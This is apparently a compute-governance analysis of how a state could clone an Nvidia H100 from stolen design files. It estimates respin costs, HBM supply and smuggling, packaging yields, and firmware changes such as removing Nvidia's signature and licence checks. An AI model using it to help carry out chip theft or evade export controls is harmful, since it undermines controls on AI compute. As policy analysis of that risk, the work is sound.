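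SMIC has not published a mask count for N+3, but a rough calculation also gives more than 100. SemiAnalysis puts the most advanced processes at over 60 masks, and TSMC uses EUV for more than ten of N5's layers. Replacing ten EUV masks with five DUV masks each would add 40 to the set.

DUV masks are at least cheaper than EUV masks. In Bloch's industry forum thread, *Masks for photo-lithography*, anonymous posters guessed that a DUV mask costs between $20,000 and $150,000 and an EUV mask from $100,000 to more than $300,000. The lower guesses cover only the physical plate. Engineers must first adjust the shapes on it to compensate for the way light blurs them, and this preparation can cost more than the plate. A hundred DUV masks at $150,000 each would cost $15 million. The budget below allows $30 million, which is deliberately high.

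If the team splits the H100's design across two dies, it should try to make them identical, so that it could print both from one mask set and rotate one of them in the package. Two different dies would need two mask sets, and each die could need its own respins.

Test wafers cost little by comparison. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reports a 2020 model with prices of $9,346 for a 7 nm wafer and $16,988 for a 5 nm one. SMIC charges up to 50% more than TSMC, so a hundred test wafers there might cost $1.4–2.5 million.

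### Full and metal-only respins

Wong and colleagues write that the first version of a chip, labeled A0, rarely goes into production. If the transistors have to change, the next version is B0, which usually needs a full mask set and another complete round of checks. If new wiring is enough, the next version is A1, which needs only some of the metal-layer masks replaced. Designers prepare for such repairs by scattering unused gates across the die. They can also test a repair on a finished chip with a focused ion beam before ordering masks.

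A metal-only respin saves time as well as money, because the foundry can hold some of the first wafers once their transistors are complete and wait for the engineers to decide on the wiring.

Engineers disagree about how much of a mask set a typical respin replaces. One commenter on the SemiAnalysis article argued that most corrections affect only a few masks. Another replied that "respin" usually means changing the transistor layers and the lower wiring, which at advanced nodes costs nearly as much as a new set. The second view probably fits N+3 better, because SMIC needs the most masks for the finest wiring. If a typical fine wiring layer takes five masks, changing two of those layers could require ten new masks.

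Even Nvidia sometimes has to change masks late. In 2024 it altered one of the masks for its Blackwell accelerator to improve yield, according to Fortune (2024). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the chip needed no functional changes (Quartz). Technical problems had reportedly delayed Blackwell by three months or more (CRN, *Nvidia*).

Intel has had much worse delays. Its Ice Lake server processor first ran in December 2018 but did not go on sale until April 2021, after six revisions. The next one, Sapphire Rapids, first ran in June 2020, and Intel was still correcting it two years and 12 versions later. SemiAnalysis blamed the delays on Intel's testing before tape-out and said that Nvidia often takes less than a year.

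### The dispute over design costs

IBS estimated in 2018 that a 5 nm chip would cost $542.2 million to design. The trade publication Semiconductor Engineering doubts this figure because IBS has cut its earlier estimates so sharply. Between 2014 and 2018, IBS lowered its figure for a 16/14 nm chip from about $310 million to $106 million, and for a 28 nm chip from about $85 million to $51 million. IBS may have overestimated at first, or the work may have become cheaper as engineers learned the new processes.

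Semiconductor Engineering applies a similar reduction and arrives at about $280 million for 5 nm and $160 million for 7 nm. This correction is rough. The 5 nm estimate would be $185 million if it fell by as much as the 16/14 nm one did, and $325 million if it fell by as much as the 28 nm one. VBsemi's *Cost Allocation in Semiconductor Chip Production* (2022) gives higher figures, $449 million for 5 nm and $249 million for 7 nm, which it attributes to executives at the chip designer Marvell.

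In *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, Shilov reports that IBS's $725 million estimate includes about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, which is checking that a design does what its designers intended. That leaves about $257 million for everything else. Shilov points out that IBS assumed a fairly large chip, developed by a company that had no existing designs and had to create everything itself.

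SemiAnalysis, by contrast, says it has worked with several start-ups that produced 7 nm chips at TSMC for $50–75 million, including software, design and tape-out. But Shilov notes that start-ups usually license what they can and design much smaller chips, and SemiAnalysis warns that costs vary widely with the type of chip.

Both estimates can be right for the projects they describe, but a data-centre accelerator is closer to IBS's large chip than to a typical start-up's chip. TechRadar's *Nvidia, look away! OpenAI is almost ready to deliver first prototype* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's first accelerator could have cost more than $500 million to design.

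A clone would be cheaper to design than IBS's hypothetical chip, because the team would already have the RTL and might be able to use the original's software. Software makes up 43% of the 2 nm estimate. Cutting the 5 nm estimates by the same share reduces $280 million to about $160 million, and $542 million to about $310 million. The team would also save some architecture work, but would spend more on understanding circuits it had not designed.

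### How often first chips fail

The design-software company Siemens EDA and Wilson Research Group surveyed 604 people for the *2026 Functional Verification Study*. 320 worked on ordinary chips, which the study calls ICs or ASICs, and 284 worked on FPGAs, whose logic customers can rearrange after buying them.

According to Siemens EDA, only 5% of the first group reported first-silicon success, meaning that their first version could go into production. In 2024 the figure was 14.4%. Most respondents needed several versions. Verification took about half of project time, and most projects were late.

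Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who presented the results, cautions that the survey does not establish why first-silicon success fell. Chips have gained processors, software and security features at the same time, and many respondents worked on processors and accelerators. Siemens also sells verification software, so it has a commercial interest in the results. The 5% figure represents only about 16 of the 320 respondents.

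Comparisons with years before 2024 are even less reliable. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* reports that the researchers recruited from industry lists until 2022, then switched to a company that supplies survey participants. Unusually many people also skipped certain questions in 2024. The 2022 survey found a first-silicon success rate of 24% (SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*), but part of the drop since then may come from surveying different people.

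For a clone, the causes of respins matter more than the exact percentage. In the 2022 survey, the five most common causes were logic errors, analogue circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield. Nvidia has already found most of the logic errors in a chip it sells, so a team with the complete RTL would start with fewer of them. The other four causes depend heavily on the manufacturing process, so moving the chip to N+3 would expose the team to all four again.

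The team might also have little experience with such large chips. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* found that first-silicon success had declined especially sharply among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own. A state could avoid this inexperience by using engineers from Huawei, but it should still expect at least one respin, and two would not be surprising.

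### Debugging someone else's chip

Verification engineers compare the simulated chip's outputs with those of a reference model, a simpler program that calculates the right answers. They also track which situations they have tested. Wong and colleagues explain that covering the last 10% of situations can take weeks of specially written tests, and that companies choose which situations to test partly from experience with earlier chips. Without the original test environment, the clone team would have to write its own reference model and guess which rare situations Nvidia's engineers had chosen to test.

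Some checks do not require knowing what the original designers intended. Equivalence-checking software can prove that a netlist performs the same functions as the RTL it came from, which would catch mistakes in the conversion to SMIC's cells. It would not show whether the team had been right to delete a licence check or to let a memory respond one clock cycle later, because those changes are meant to make the design behave differently.

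The team could also run the RTL on an emulator, a large machine full of FPGAs that imitates the chip about 1,000 times faster than ordinary simulation. This would let the team start developing the firmware months before the first chips arrived. The two leading emulators come from Synopsys and Cadence, so a blacklisted company might need a Chinese substitute.

The difficulties increase when the first chips come back. Suppose one stops responding after six hours of training. The cause could be a mistake in the port, a weak circuit, a manufacturing defect or firmware written for the original's timing. It could also be a fault in the original design that Nvidia already knows about. Companies keep lists of such faults, called errata, and often work around them in firmware. Without Nvidia's list, the team could spend weeks looking for its own mistake when the fault was in the original, or remove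 odd-looking code without realizing that it works around a known fault.

Faults often arise where separately tested parts meet. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* says that some of these interactions are "never stated explicitly until bring-up exposes them". Stolen design documents may therefore omit them. Nvidia's engineers can ask the colleague who designed the circuit, but the clone team could do so only by recruiting that person.

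Unlike Nvidia when it tested its first H100, the team would have a working H100 for comparison. It could run the same program on its copy and the genuine chip and look for the point where the results diverged. This would help find wrong answers but would be less useful for intermittent timing faults, because engineers cannot easily see the signals inside the genuine chip.

### A budget and a schedule

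The following estimate assumes that the team has the complete RTL and test environment, designs one die for N+3 and puts two copies of it in each package. It also assumes that every respin is a full one.

The first layout takes 24 months. Marc Swinnen of the design-software company Ansys told Semiconductor Engineering that a new Apple chip takes 18 months and hundreds of designers. Xiaomi spent four years on its 3 nm phone processor, according to Caixin's *Xiaomi Unveils First Self-Developed 3nm System-on-Chip Rivaling Apple’s A18 Pro* (2025). A clone team would have less to invent than Xiaomi did but would know the design less well than Apple's engineers know theirs.

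Mask-making takes one month. Individual masks for the 7–10 nm generations took 11 or 12 days in 2017 and 2019 surveys (Semiconductor Engineering), and a mask shop can work on several at once.

The table assumes that wafers take six months, which is what JP Morgan's analysts estimate for SMIC. It also shows a four-month version, because foundries can speed up test wafers by moving them to the front of the queue at each machine. Wong and colleagues say 8–12 weeks is typical from tape-out to first chips, but their figure is for foundries faster than SMIC.

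Testing the chips and correcting the design takes three months per round. Each full respin therefore adds ten months, or eight if SMIC hurries the test wafers. Once a version passes, the first production wafers take another six months.

The budget includes $160–310 million for design work up to the first tape-out and $33 million for masks and test wafers at every tape-out or respin. Each respin also keeps 500 engineers employed for ten more months. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, that adds $42 million, for a total of about $75 million per respin.

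| Full respins | Development cost | First production chips, six-month test wafers | First production chips, four-month test wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $190–340 million | 40 months | 38 months |
| One | $270–420 million | 50 months | 46 months |
| Two | $340–490 million | 60 months | 54 months |
| Three | $420–570 million | 70 months | 62 months |

A metal-only respin, which changes only the chip's wiring, would take seven months instead of ten if SMIC kept wafers with finished transistors and needed only three months to add the wiring. Using two different dies would add about $30 million in mask costs to every round, but little time if SMIC made both at once.

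The 24 months of design work is the least certain assumption. A team with only an unlabelled netlist could take far longer, and every respin would be harder to diagnose. But Live in the Future's *OpenAI Designed Jalapeño in 9 Months* claims that OpenAI's first accelerator went from a blank schematic to engineering samples in only nine months. This secondary account needs confirmation, and the nine months do not include the later wait for production chips.

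### Whether money or time is the constraint

If China used 24,000 advanced wafers a year to make the clone, they would cost about $340–610 million at the prices above. One year of wafers could cost more than the whole development programme, and the state would still have to pay for memory, packaging and data centres. A government that could afford to make and run the clone at this scale could also afford several failed versions. Xiaomi, a phone company, was prepared to consider spending more than ten times as much on its own chips.

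The state could also spend money to save time. It could start production wafers before testing was complete, at the risk of having to scrap them. A month's supply would cost roughly $30–50 million, and starting early would save about three months if the design turned out to be sound. The state could also tape out two versions at once, one with more cautious timing.

But however much money the team has, it must wait for SMIC to make each set of chips before it can debug them. It also needs experienced engineers, who are in demand at Huawei and other Chinese designers. AI tools may eventually shorten the work. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants said they used AI for verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% said it was broadly integrated.

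Even with a complete theft and a cooperative foundry, the clone would arrive about four to six years after the team received the design, assuming one to three respins. Its lag behind the original would depend on when the theft took place. Nvidia probably needs a year or more to turn finished RTL into a chip on sale, so a thief who obtained the files as soon as they were finished could reduce the lag to three to five years. A state that waited until it could buy the chip and recognise its value would lose that head start.

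## Memory and packaging: the parts a copied design does not supply

A stolen accelerator design shows how the processor exchanges data with its memory, but another company makes the memory, so the thief must obtain it separately. In 2026, Huawei's likely share of Chinese-made HBM would have been enough for roughly 160,000 to 290,000 clones if Huawei used none for its own chips. Supply should be much larger by 2030, when a clone started now might reach production, though Chinese memory will probably still be at least a generation behind. Packaging is a smaller obstacle, because Chinese companies already do it and can still buy most of the tools.

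### How memory makers build a stack

An HBM stack begins as several wafers of DRAM. The manufacturer etches deep holes into each die and fills them with copper to make through-silicon vias (TSVs), the vertical wires that will connect the layers. It grinds the wafers down to tens of micrometres thick and cuts out the dies. It then stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die, which exchanges data with the processor, and usually joins the layers with tiny solder bumps.

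HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies and must meet stricter specifications, so fewer work. Stacking causes further losses, because thin dies crack and warp, and one bad joint can ruin the stack. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that 35% of CXMT's dies for eight-layer HBM3 work and that 70% of stacks survive assembly. This implies an overall yield of about 25% (0.35 × 0.70).

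Taller stacks are harder to assemble. If each layer adds the same risk of failure, a 70% assembly yield for eight layers becomes 0.70^(12/8), or 59%, for twelve. The overall yield would then be about 20%.

These figures assume that CXMT tests its dies before stacking them. If it stacked dies at random when only 35% worked, about one stack in 4,400 would contain eight good ones.

### Matching the memory to the processor

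The bandwidth of a stack, which is the amount of data it can deliver each second, depends on how many data wires it has and how fast each one runs:

bandwidth = number of data wires × transfers per second ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. The table gives the approximate top speed of each generation.

| Generation | Data wires | Billion transfers per second, per wire | Bandwidth per stack |
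|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 1,024 | 3.2 | 410 GB/s |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 GB/s |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 9.6 | 1,229 GB/s |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 8 | 2,048 GB/s |

The generations also differ in voltage, contact positions and how they group the wires into channels. A processor's memory interface therefore works with one generation, or with two if its designers planned for both. Nvidia designed the H100 to work with two. The main version gets 3.35 TB/s from five HBM3 stacks, and the plug-in card version gets 2 TB/s from HBM2E, a faster kind of HBM2. Neither could use HBM4, which has twice as many wires.

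CXMT's best memory is probably fast enough for an H100 clone, which needs 670 GB/s from each stack. Nvidia's Blackwell needs about 1,000 GB/s from each of its eight stacks. A Blackwell clone limited to HBM3 speeds would lose nearly a fifth of its bandwidth.

Two trends could make it harder to match memory to a copied processor. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to develop custom HBM that departs from the industry standard. If CXMT's lines switch to Huawei's design, a clone team would have to adopt Huawei's interface or persuade CXMT to make standard stacks as well. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia is developing custom base dies that will contain some of the memory-control circuits now on the processor. Someone who stole only the processor's RTL would not get those circuits.

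### The export ban and the stockpile

The United States restricted HBM exports to China on December 2, 2024, and gave companies until December 31 to comply with most of the rules, according to a Commerce Department notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024). ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* explains that the restriction applies to memory with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. That is 220 GB/s for a 110 mm² stack, which is low enough to include even slow HBM2. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes an exception for some shipments below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, or about 360 GB/s for the same stack, so slower HBM2 can qualify but newer generations cannot.

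Chinese companies had plenty of warning, because the US government had been signalling the controls for nine months (AI Frontiers, *High-Bandwidth Memory*, 2026). *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Samsung supplied China with 11.4 million stacks, including 7 million in the month between the controls' announcement and the compliance date. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million.

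At 16 GB each, 13 million stacks hold 208 million GB, which would have been enough for 2.6 million H100 clones with 80 GB each if none were lost in packaging. Most of the stacks were HBM2E, which the H100's design can use. But Huawei has put most of the stacks into its own accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that at the start of 2026 Huawei had enough left for about 280,000 of its Ascend 910C chips, and expects Huawei to use the rest during the year.

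So a clone that reaches production around 2030 will get nothing from this stockpile unless someone has set part of it aside. But the episode shows how much memory a state can collect when it knows a ban is coming.

### Smuggled memory

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that one large smuggling channel, through two distributors of Samsung memory, had closed. Smuggling continued by other routes. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole* reports a broker's claim that the price of an HBM3E stack in China has risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. At that price, the five stacks for one H100 clone would cost $20,000, and the memory for 100,000 clones $2 billion, several times the estimated cost of developing the clone.

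Nobody outside the trade knows how much HBM is smuggled. Epoch AI's guess for 2026 is about 7.7 million GB, enough for 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with 96 GB each. To make such estimates, Epoch assumed that the two distributors' excess revenue came from smuggled HBM and converted it to memory at $15 per GB. It calls the result highly speculative. If the distributors charged more than $15 per GB, they sold less memory than Epoch estimates.

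Huawei seems to be counting on foreign memory. SBS's *한국산 HBM 빼돌리는 중국 업자 "이건 애국*, which summarises reporting by The Information, says that Huawei told some customers its next flagship, the 960DT, would largely use HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. It also told some of them to find the memory themselves. SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since the US restrictions of 2020. If the report is right, Huawei does not expect to get enough Chinese HBM, even though it has better access to it than any other customer.

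### What Chinese factories produce

Reuters reported in October 2026 (via The Standard) that 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One of Reuters' two sources said CXMT's memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and planned to begin limited production within two months.

The sources were anonymous and neither company commented, but the range is consistent with the 25% estimate for HBM3 that Wang and colleagues published in June. At 25%, CXMT has to start nearly three times as many dies as SK Hynix for each die that ends up in a working stack.

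CXMT also has little commercial reason to make HBM. Wang and colleagues calculate that it gets more than three times as many bits from a wafer of ordinary DRAM as from a wafer of HBM, at a higher profit margin. They estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. They expect this to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, largely because they think the government will insist on it. State investors own more than 30% of the company, so the government could probably also insist that it make HBM for a copied chip.

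Forecasts of China's HBM output in 2026 vary widely:

| Forecast | HBM stacks | Accelerators they could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | About 2 million, from CXMT | 250,000–300,000, with eight stacks each |
| AI Frontiers, February 2026 | About 7 million, from all Chinese makers | About 600,000, with eight stacks each |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | About 960,000 in finished chips, Huawei's share only | 240,000, with four stacks each |

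AI Frontiers describes its 7 million units as dies, but its calculation works only if they are complete stacks.

Recent reporting supports the lower forecasts. In November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) concluded that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. Epoch expects XMC, a Wuhan chipmaker, to produce a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. XMC has been building a 3,000-wafer-a-month line since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed any production. In Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*, a senior analyst at Counterpoint Research called CXMT's HBM "unproven at scale".

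Earlier announcements have also proved premature. In August 2024, Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* repeated a report that CXMT had started mass production two years early. More than two years later, HBM still contributes almost nothing to CXMT's revenue.

### How many clones the memory could supply

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's supply of Chinese HBM for 2026 is enough for 240,000 chips with 96 GB each, or about 23 million GB in total. If Huawei gave up all of it, that would be enough for 288,000 clones of the H100, with 80 GB each, or 163,000 clones of the H200, which combines the H100's processor with 141 GB.

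The first of these numbers is too high because memory comes in whole stacks. Each 96 GB chip uses four 24 GB stacks, so Huawei would have 960,000 stacks. An H100 clone needs five stacks to reach full bandwidth, whatever their capacity.

| Clone | Limit by gigabytes | Limit by 24 GB stacks |
|---|---|---|
| H100, five stacks | 288,000 | 192,000 |
| H200, six stacks | 163,000 | 160,000 |

CXMT could reach the higher H100 figure only by making shorter stacks, or stacks of smaller dies, from the same amount of working memory.

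Epoch assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's. If the state also took the quarter of CXMT's HBM that goes to other companies, the limits based on gigabytes would rise to about 370,000 and 210,000 clones. If XMC produced nothing, Huawei's share of CXMT's output would supply only about 254,000 or 144,000. If CXMT had not reached volume production by November, even these lower figures are probably too high for 2026.

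Other Chinese chip designers would resist losing their memory supply. Cambricon's next accelerator carries 196 GB of HBM3, according to a brokerage note quoted in Wallstreetcn's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*. Making 100,000 of these accelerators would use almost 20 million GB, nearly as much as Huawei's whole share.

Accelerator prices also suggest a shortage. In September 2026, Reuters' sources said that Huawei had raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and two smaller companies, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, had made similar increases, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. Cambricon responded that it had published no information about price increases, which does not directly deny the report.

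AI Frontiers estimates that HBM makes up half of an AI chip's production cost. If so, doubling the price of memory would raise the chip's cost by 50%. The clone would need the same memory, so its cost would increase by the same amount.

A clone project started in late 2026 would not need memory for production until about 2030, when supply should be far larger. Epoch calculates that buying ten times Huawei's 2028 domestic HBM supply would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per GB. This implies a supply of roughly 270 million GB that year, almost 12 times as much as in 2026. That would be enough for more than three million clones with 80 GB each, so logic wafers would run short well before memory did.

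That growth is uncertain because it depends on CXMT improving its yields and buying more equipment. According to one analysis cited by AI Frontiers, CXMT probably has enough tools for HBM production through 2026 or 2027, but will then have difficulty expanding.

Even with more memory, a state might still lack the type a copied chip needs. Copying a Rubin-generation accelerator would require HBM4, and people familiar with CXMT estimate that it is three to five years behind the leading manufacturers. Huawei plans for its late-2028 accelerator to have 14.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, while Nvidia's Rubin has 22 TB/s. Even if Huawei meets its target, a Rubin clone using that accelerator's memory would have about a third less bandwidth than the original.

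### Putting the package together

A team with working logic dies and enough memory still needs an interposer to connect them. The logic die's layout shows where the contacts are, but the interposer has a separate layout, which the thief may not have. If the team split the processor across two dies, it would have to draw a new interposer layout anyway.

SMIC should find the interposer fairly easy to make, because the interposer's wires are much coarser than those on the logic die. The size is harder to handle. Two 500 mm² logic dies and five memory stacks cover about 1,550 mm², or 1.8 times the reticle limit, before allowing for the gaps between them, so SMIC would have to print the interposer in several exposures and join the patterns. The clone's package would still not be unusually ambitious, since TSMC's largest packages in 2026 are three times this size and Huawei's 910C already combines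 two 665 mm² dies with eight stacks.

Assembly is the last step. Workers place the logic dies and memory stacks on the interposer, bond them, mount the interposer on its base and test the result. Failures are most expensive at this stage because a fault can waste all the good parts in the package.

The team must therefore test every die before packaging it. At the defect density used earlier for SMIC, about 27% of 500 mm² dies would be free of fatal defects. If the team packaged untested dies, only 7% of packages would have two good dies, and the team would lose the memory in the other 93%. Spare blocks would improve these odds.

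Some faults appear only after assembly. If 2% of the parts that pass their tests are actually bad, a package with two logic dies and five memory stacks has an 87% chance of containing no bad part. If assembly succeeds 90% of the time, the overall packaging yield is 78%.

These percentages are invented, but the result is close to published figures. Industry sources told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that about 75% of 910Cs had completed advanced packaging, according to TrendForce. The wording is ambiguous, but it probably refers to yield. Epoch assumes a packaging yield of 80%, and AI Frontiers assumes 70%.

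With a packaging yield of 75%, the team would have to assemble 133,000 packages to get 100,000 working H100 clones. The failed packages would contain about 167,000 memory stacks. At the smugglers' price of $4,000 each, they would cost about $670 million, more than the estimated cost of developing the clone. Better packaging would therefore help a project short of memory more than packaging's modest share of the budget suggests.

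### Chinese packaging companies and their tools

Packaging is one of the stronger parts of China's chip industry. Foreign chip companies have sent assembly work to JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades, and Epoch considers this experience an advantage.

It is less clear how far these companies have got with stacking HBM. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron do this work themselves, but CXMT relies partly on outside companies. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that JCET and Tongfu were building TSV and stacking lines for CXMT's wafers, but Tongfu's filings mention only the packaging of ordinary DRAM and flash memory, according to Tom's Hardware. Wang and colleagues expect this work to be easier for CXMT than making the dies, because export controls affect it less.

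There is even less evidence about SJ Semiconductor, another Chinese packaging company. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (2025), a summary of a SemiAnalysis report, lists it with XMC as a Huawei affiliate that was developing HBM at research scale. JCET and Tongfu are therefore the safer candidates to package cloned chips in large numbers.

CXMT is also building its own HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, at a cost of at least $2.5 billion. Tom's Hardware reports a planned capacity of about 30,000 units a month. If a unit is one stack, the plant could supply only 72,000 H100 clones a year. If it is a wafer of memory dies, the capacity matches the 30,000 wafers a month that Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to devote to HBM by the end of 2026. The second reading makes more sense for such an expensive plant.

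US export controls cover only some of the tools for this work. Epoch AI lists them by step:

| Step | Main suppliers | Does the United States control the tools? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes for TSVs | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's, but not Tokyo Electron's |
| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Grinding wafers thin | DISCO, Accretech | In a few cases |
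| Cutting out the dies | DISCO, Panasonic and others | No |
| Bonding two whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Bonding single dies without solder | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

TSV tools are the most serious gap. *Scaling the Memory Wall* identifies them as the main limit on how quickly a manufacturer can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. Patel and colleagues argue that CXMT can still buy the most important ones from Japan. They also think controls on the newest machines for bonding HBM layers matter little, because older machines can do the same job more slowly without adding much to the cost.

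China seems to be buying heavily while it can. It accounted for about 27% of sales at Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond single dies without solder, in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. The Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced a competing machine in March 2026.

### Huawei's plan to stack logic

These bonding machines are essential to Huawei's LogicFolding, which splits a processor between two layers. The layers need far more connections between them than those in a memory stack do, and solder bumps are too large to provide that many. Huawei instead uses hybrid bonding, which presses the copper contacts of two dies directly together. Some signals can then cross between the layers instead of travelling a long way across a single die.

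Huawei released its first chip of this kind, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in a folding phone in September 2026. The chip has about 50 million contacts spaced 1.5 micrometres apart, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*. A teardown found that the lower die contains mostly cache and input-output circuits, with the computing circuits on top. This is less demanding than stacking two layers of busy arithmetic units, which would heat each other.

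Stacking also uses a lot of silicon. ITHome's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝* reports that each of the two dies measures about 121 mm², almost the same as the previous chip's single die. Huawei says the number of transistors per square millimetre of the phone's circuit board rose from 155 million to 238 million. But that is 119 million in each layer, so Huawei now gets fewer transistors from each square millimetre of wafer than before.

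The technique would be much harder to use on an accelerator. At the defect density in Epoch's phone-chip example, about half of untested pairs of phone dies would contain two good ones, but only about 1% of pairs of 800 mm² dies would. Huawei could avoid this by testing the dies and bonding only good ones, but it would then have to align each die separately instead of bonding whole wafers. Cooling would also be harder, since a phone chip produces perhaps 10 watts of heat and the H100 produces 700.

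An H100 clone would not need LogicFolding, because its two dies can sit side by side. A team copying Nvidia's planned Feynman generation, which uses stacked logic, would have to master the technique or redesign the processor to avoid it.

### Using slower memory

A clone could avoid HBM by using LPDDR, the memory in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in large quantities, but LPDDR has less bandwidth. CXMT's fastest LPDDR5X runs at 10.7 billion transfers per second, so a package with 64 data wires delivers about 85 GB/s. The clone would need about 40 of these packages to equal the H100's memory bandwidth, which would be hard to fit around one processor. A more practical design with 19 packages would reach about 1.6 TB/s, slightly less than half the H100's. Huawei's Ascend 950PR also has about 1.6 TB/s, probably from similar memory.

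The effect of slower memory depends on the task. When a language model writes an answer, the processor has to read nearly all the model's weights for each new token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the weights take up 70 GB. The processor can read them about 48 times a second at 3.35 TB/s but only 23 times at 1.6 TB/s, so each answer would take about twice as long. When the processor serves many users together, it can use each reading of the weights for all of them, but it also has to read separate stored data for every user.

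Initial training and the reading of long prompts would slow down less, because the processor uses each weight for many tokens at once. With 16-bit weights, the H100 has to process about 300 tokens together to keep its arithmetic units busy. With half the bandwidth it would need about 620, still far fewer than the many thousands that training normally involves. Some other training steps do little arithmetic on each piece of data, and those would take about twice as long.

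Patel and colleagues consider slower memory unsuitable for leading models, because models must generate huge numbers of answers during modern reinforcement learning. Clones with LPDDR could still do the initial training while scarcer chips with HBM generated the answers. A state that mainly wanted to hide a large training run might accept that arrangement.

LPDDR has different wires, voltages and commands from HBM, so to switch to it the team would have to replace the original memory controller and the circuits that drive the memory. It would also have to rewrite the firmware that sets them up.

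## Firmware, drivers and software: the strongest reason to clone

The best argument for cloning is that a clone that behaved exactly like an Nvidia accelerator could run the software most AI developers already use, while an indigenous chip needs its own. In 2026 better software can nearly triple the work a Chinese accelerator does, but the software for Chinese chips is improving quickly, and much of the clone's advantage would probably be gone by the time it reached production.

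### What CUDA gives its users

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its accelerators. It includes compilers, debugging tools and libraries of kernels, which are small programs that run on the accelerator. Most researchers describe their models in PyTorch, a free programming framework that calls a kernel for each step, and never write kernels themselves. Nvidia's chips nearly always have a tuned kernel for that step, but on another company's chip the kernel may be slow, faulty or missing.

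Epoch AI notes that the choice of inference software, which runs a finished model for users, can change performance more than tenfold on identical hardware. It attributes much of Nvidia's lead to feedback from leading AI companies, which push the chips to their limits and find the bottlenecks. Nvidia then improves the software and sometimes the next chip.

The owner of a working clone would get the results of all that work without having to do it. A university or hospital with a few programmers would benefit most. A company that trains the largest models already writes many of its own kernels and could write them for another chip, though that would take some effort. So a state that wanted ungoverned accelerators for one secret training run might care less about CUDA than one that wanted them for its whole economy.

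### What a clone could take over unchanged

Nvidia's software comes in layers, and the lower layers depend more closely on the hardware. In the table, the clone is an H100 redesigned for SMIC's N+3 process.

| Layer | What it does | Could the clone use Nvidia's version? |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch and model code | Describes the model and its training | Yes |
| CUDA libraries and compiled kernels | Do the arithmetic on the accelerator | Only if simple instructions take the same number of clock cycles |
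| Driver | Runs on the server's main processor and sends work to the accelerator | Mostly |
| Start-up firmware | Sets up memory, clocks, voltages and links | Only in part |
| Links and switches | Carry data between accelerators | Only with genuine or copied switches |

Anyone who owns an H100 has a copy of most of its firmware, on a memory chip on the circuit board and in the driver files. But the redesigned clone would have new memory, clock and link circuits, so the team would have to change the firmware that sets them up. Any change would invalidate Nvidia's signature, so the team would have to put its own key in the chip or remove the signature check. If Nvidia had encrypted the firmware, the team would also need the decryption key to edit it.

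The driver should be easier. Nvidia has published part of the driver's source code since 2022, and the driver already handles H100s with different numbers of working blocks, 132 in the main version and 114 in the plug-in card. A clone with fewer blocks might need only small changes to the driver. A clone made from two dies would have to respond to the driver as a single chip.

Compiled kernels are the most valuable layer, and a small change in the hardware can break them. On Nvidia's recent chips, the compiler sets how many clock cycles to wait for the result of a simple arithmetic instruction. Suppose a multiplication takes four cycles on the original, and the clone team spreads it over five because the signals arrive too late on N+3. Existing kernels would use the result a cycle early and calculate with the wrong number. To avoid this, the team could lower the clock speed of the whole chip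 or write a tool to correct the waiting times in every compiled file. Reads from main memory are safer because the hardware indicates when the data has arrived, so slower memory would delay a kernel without corrupting its results.

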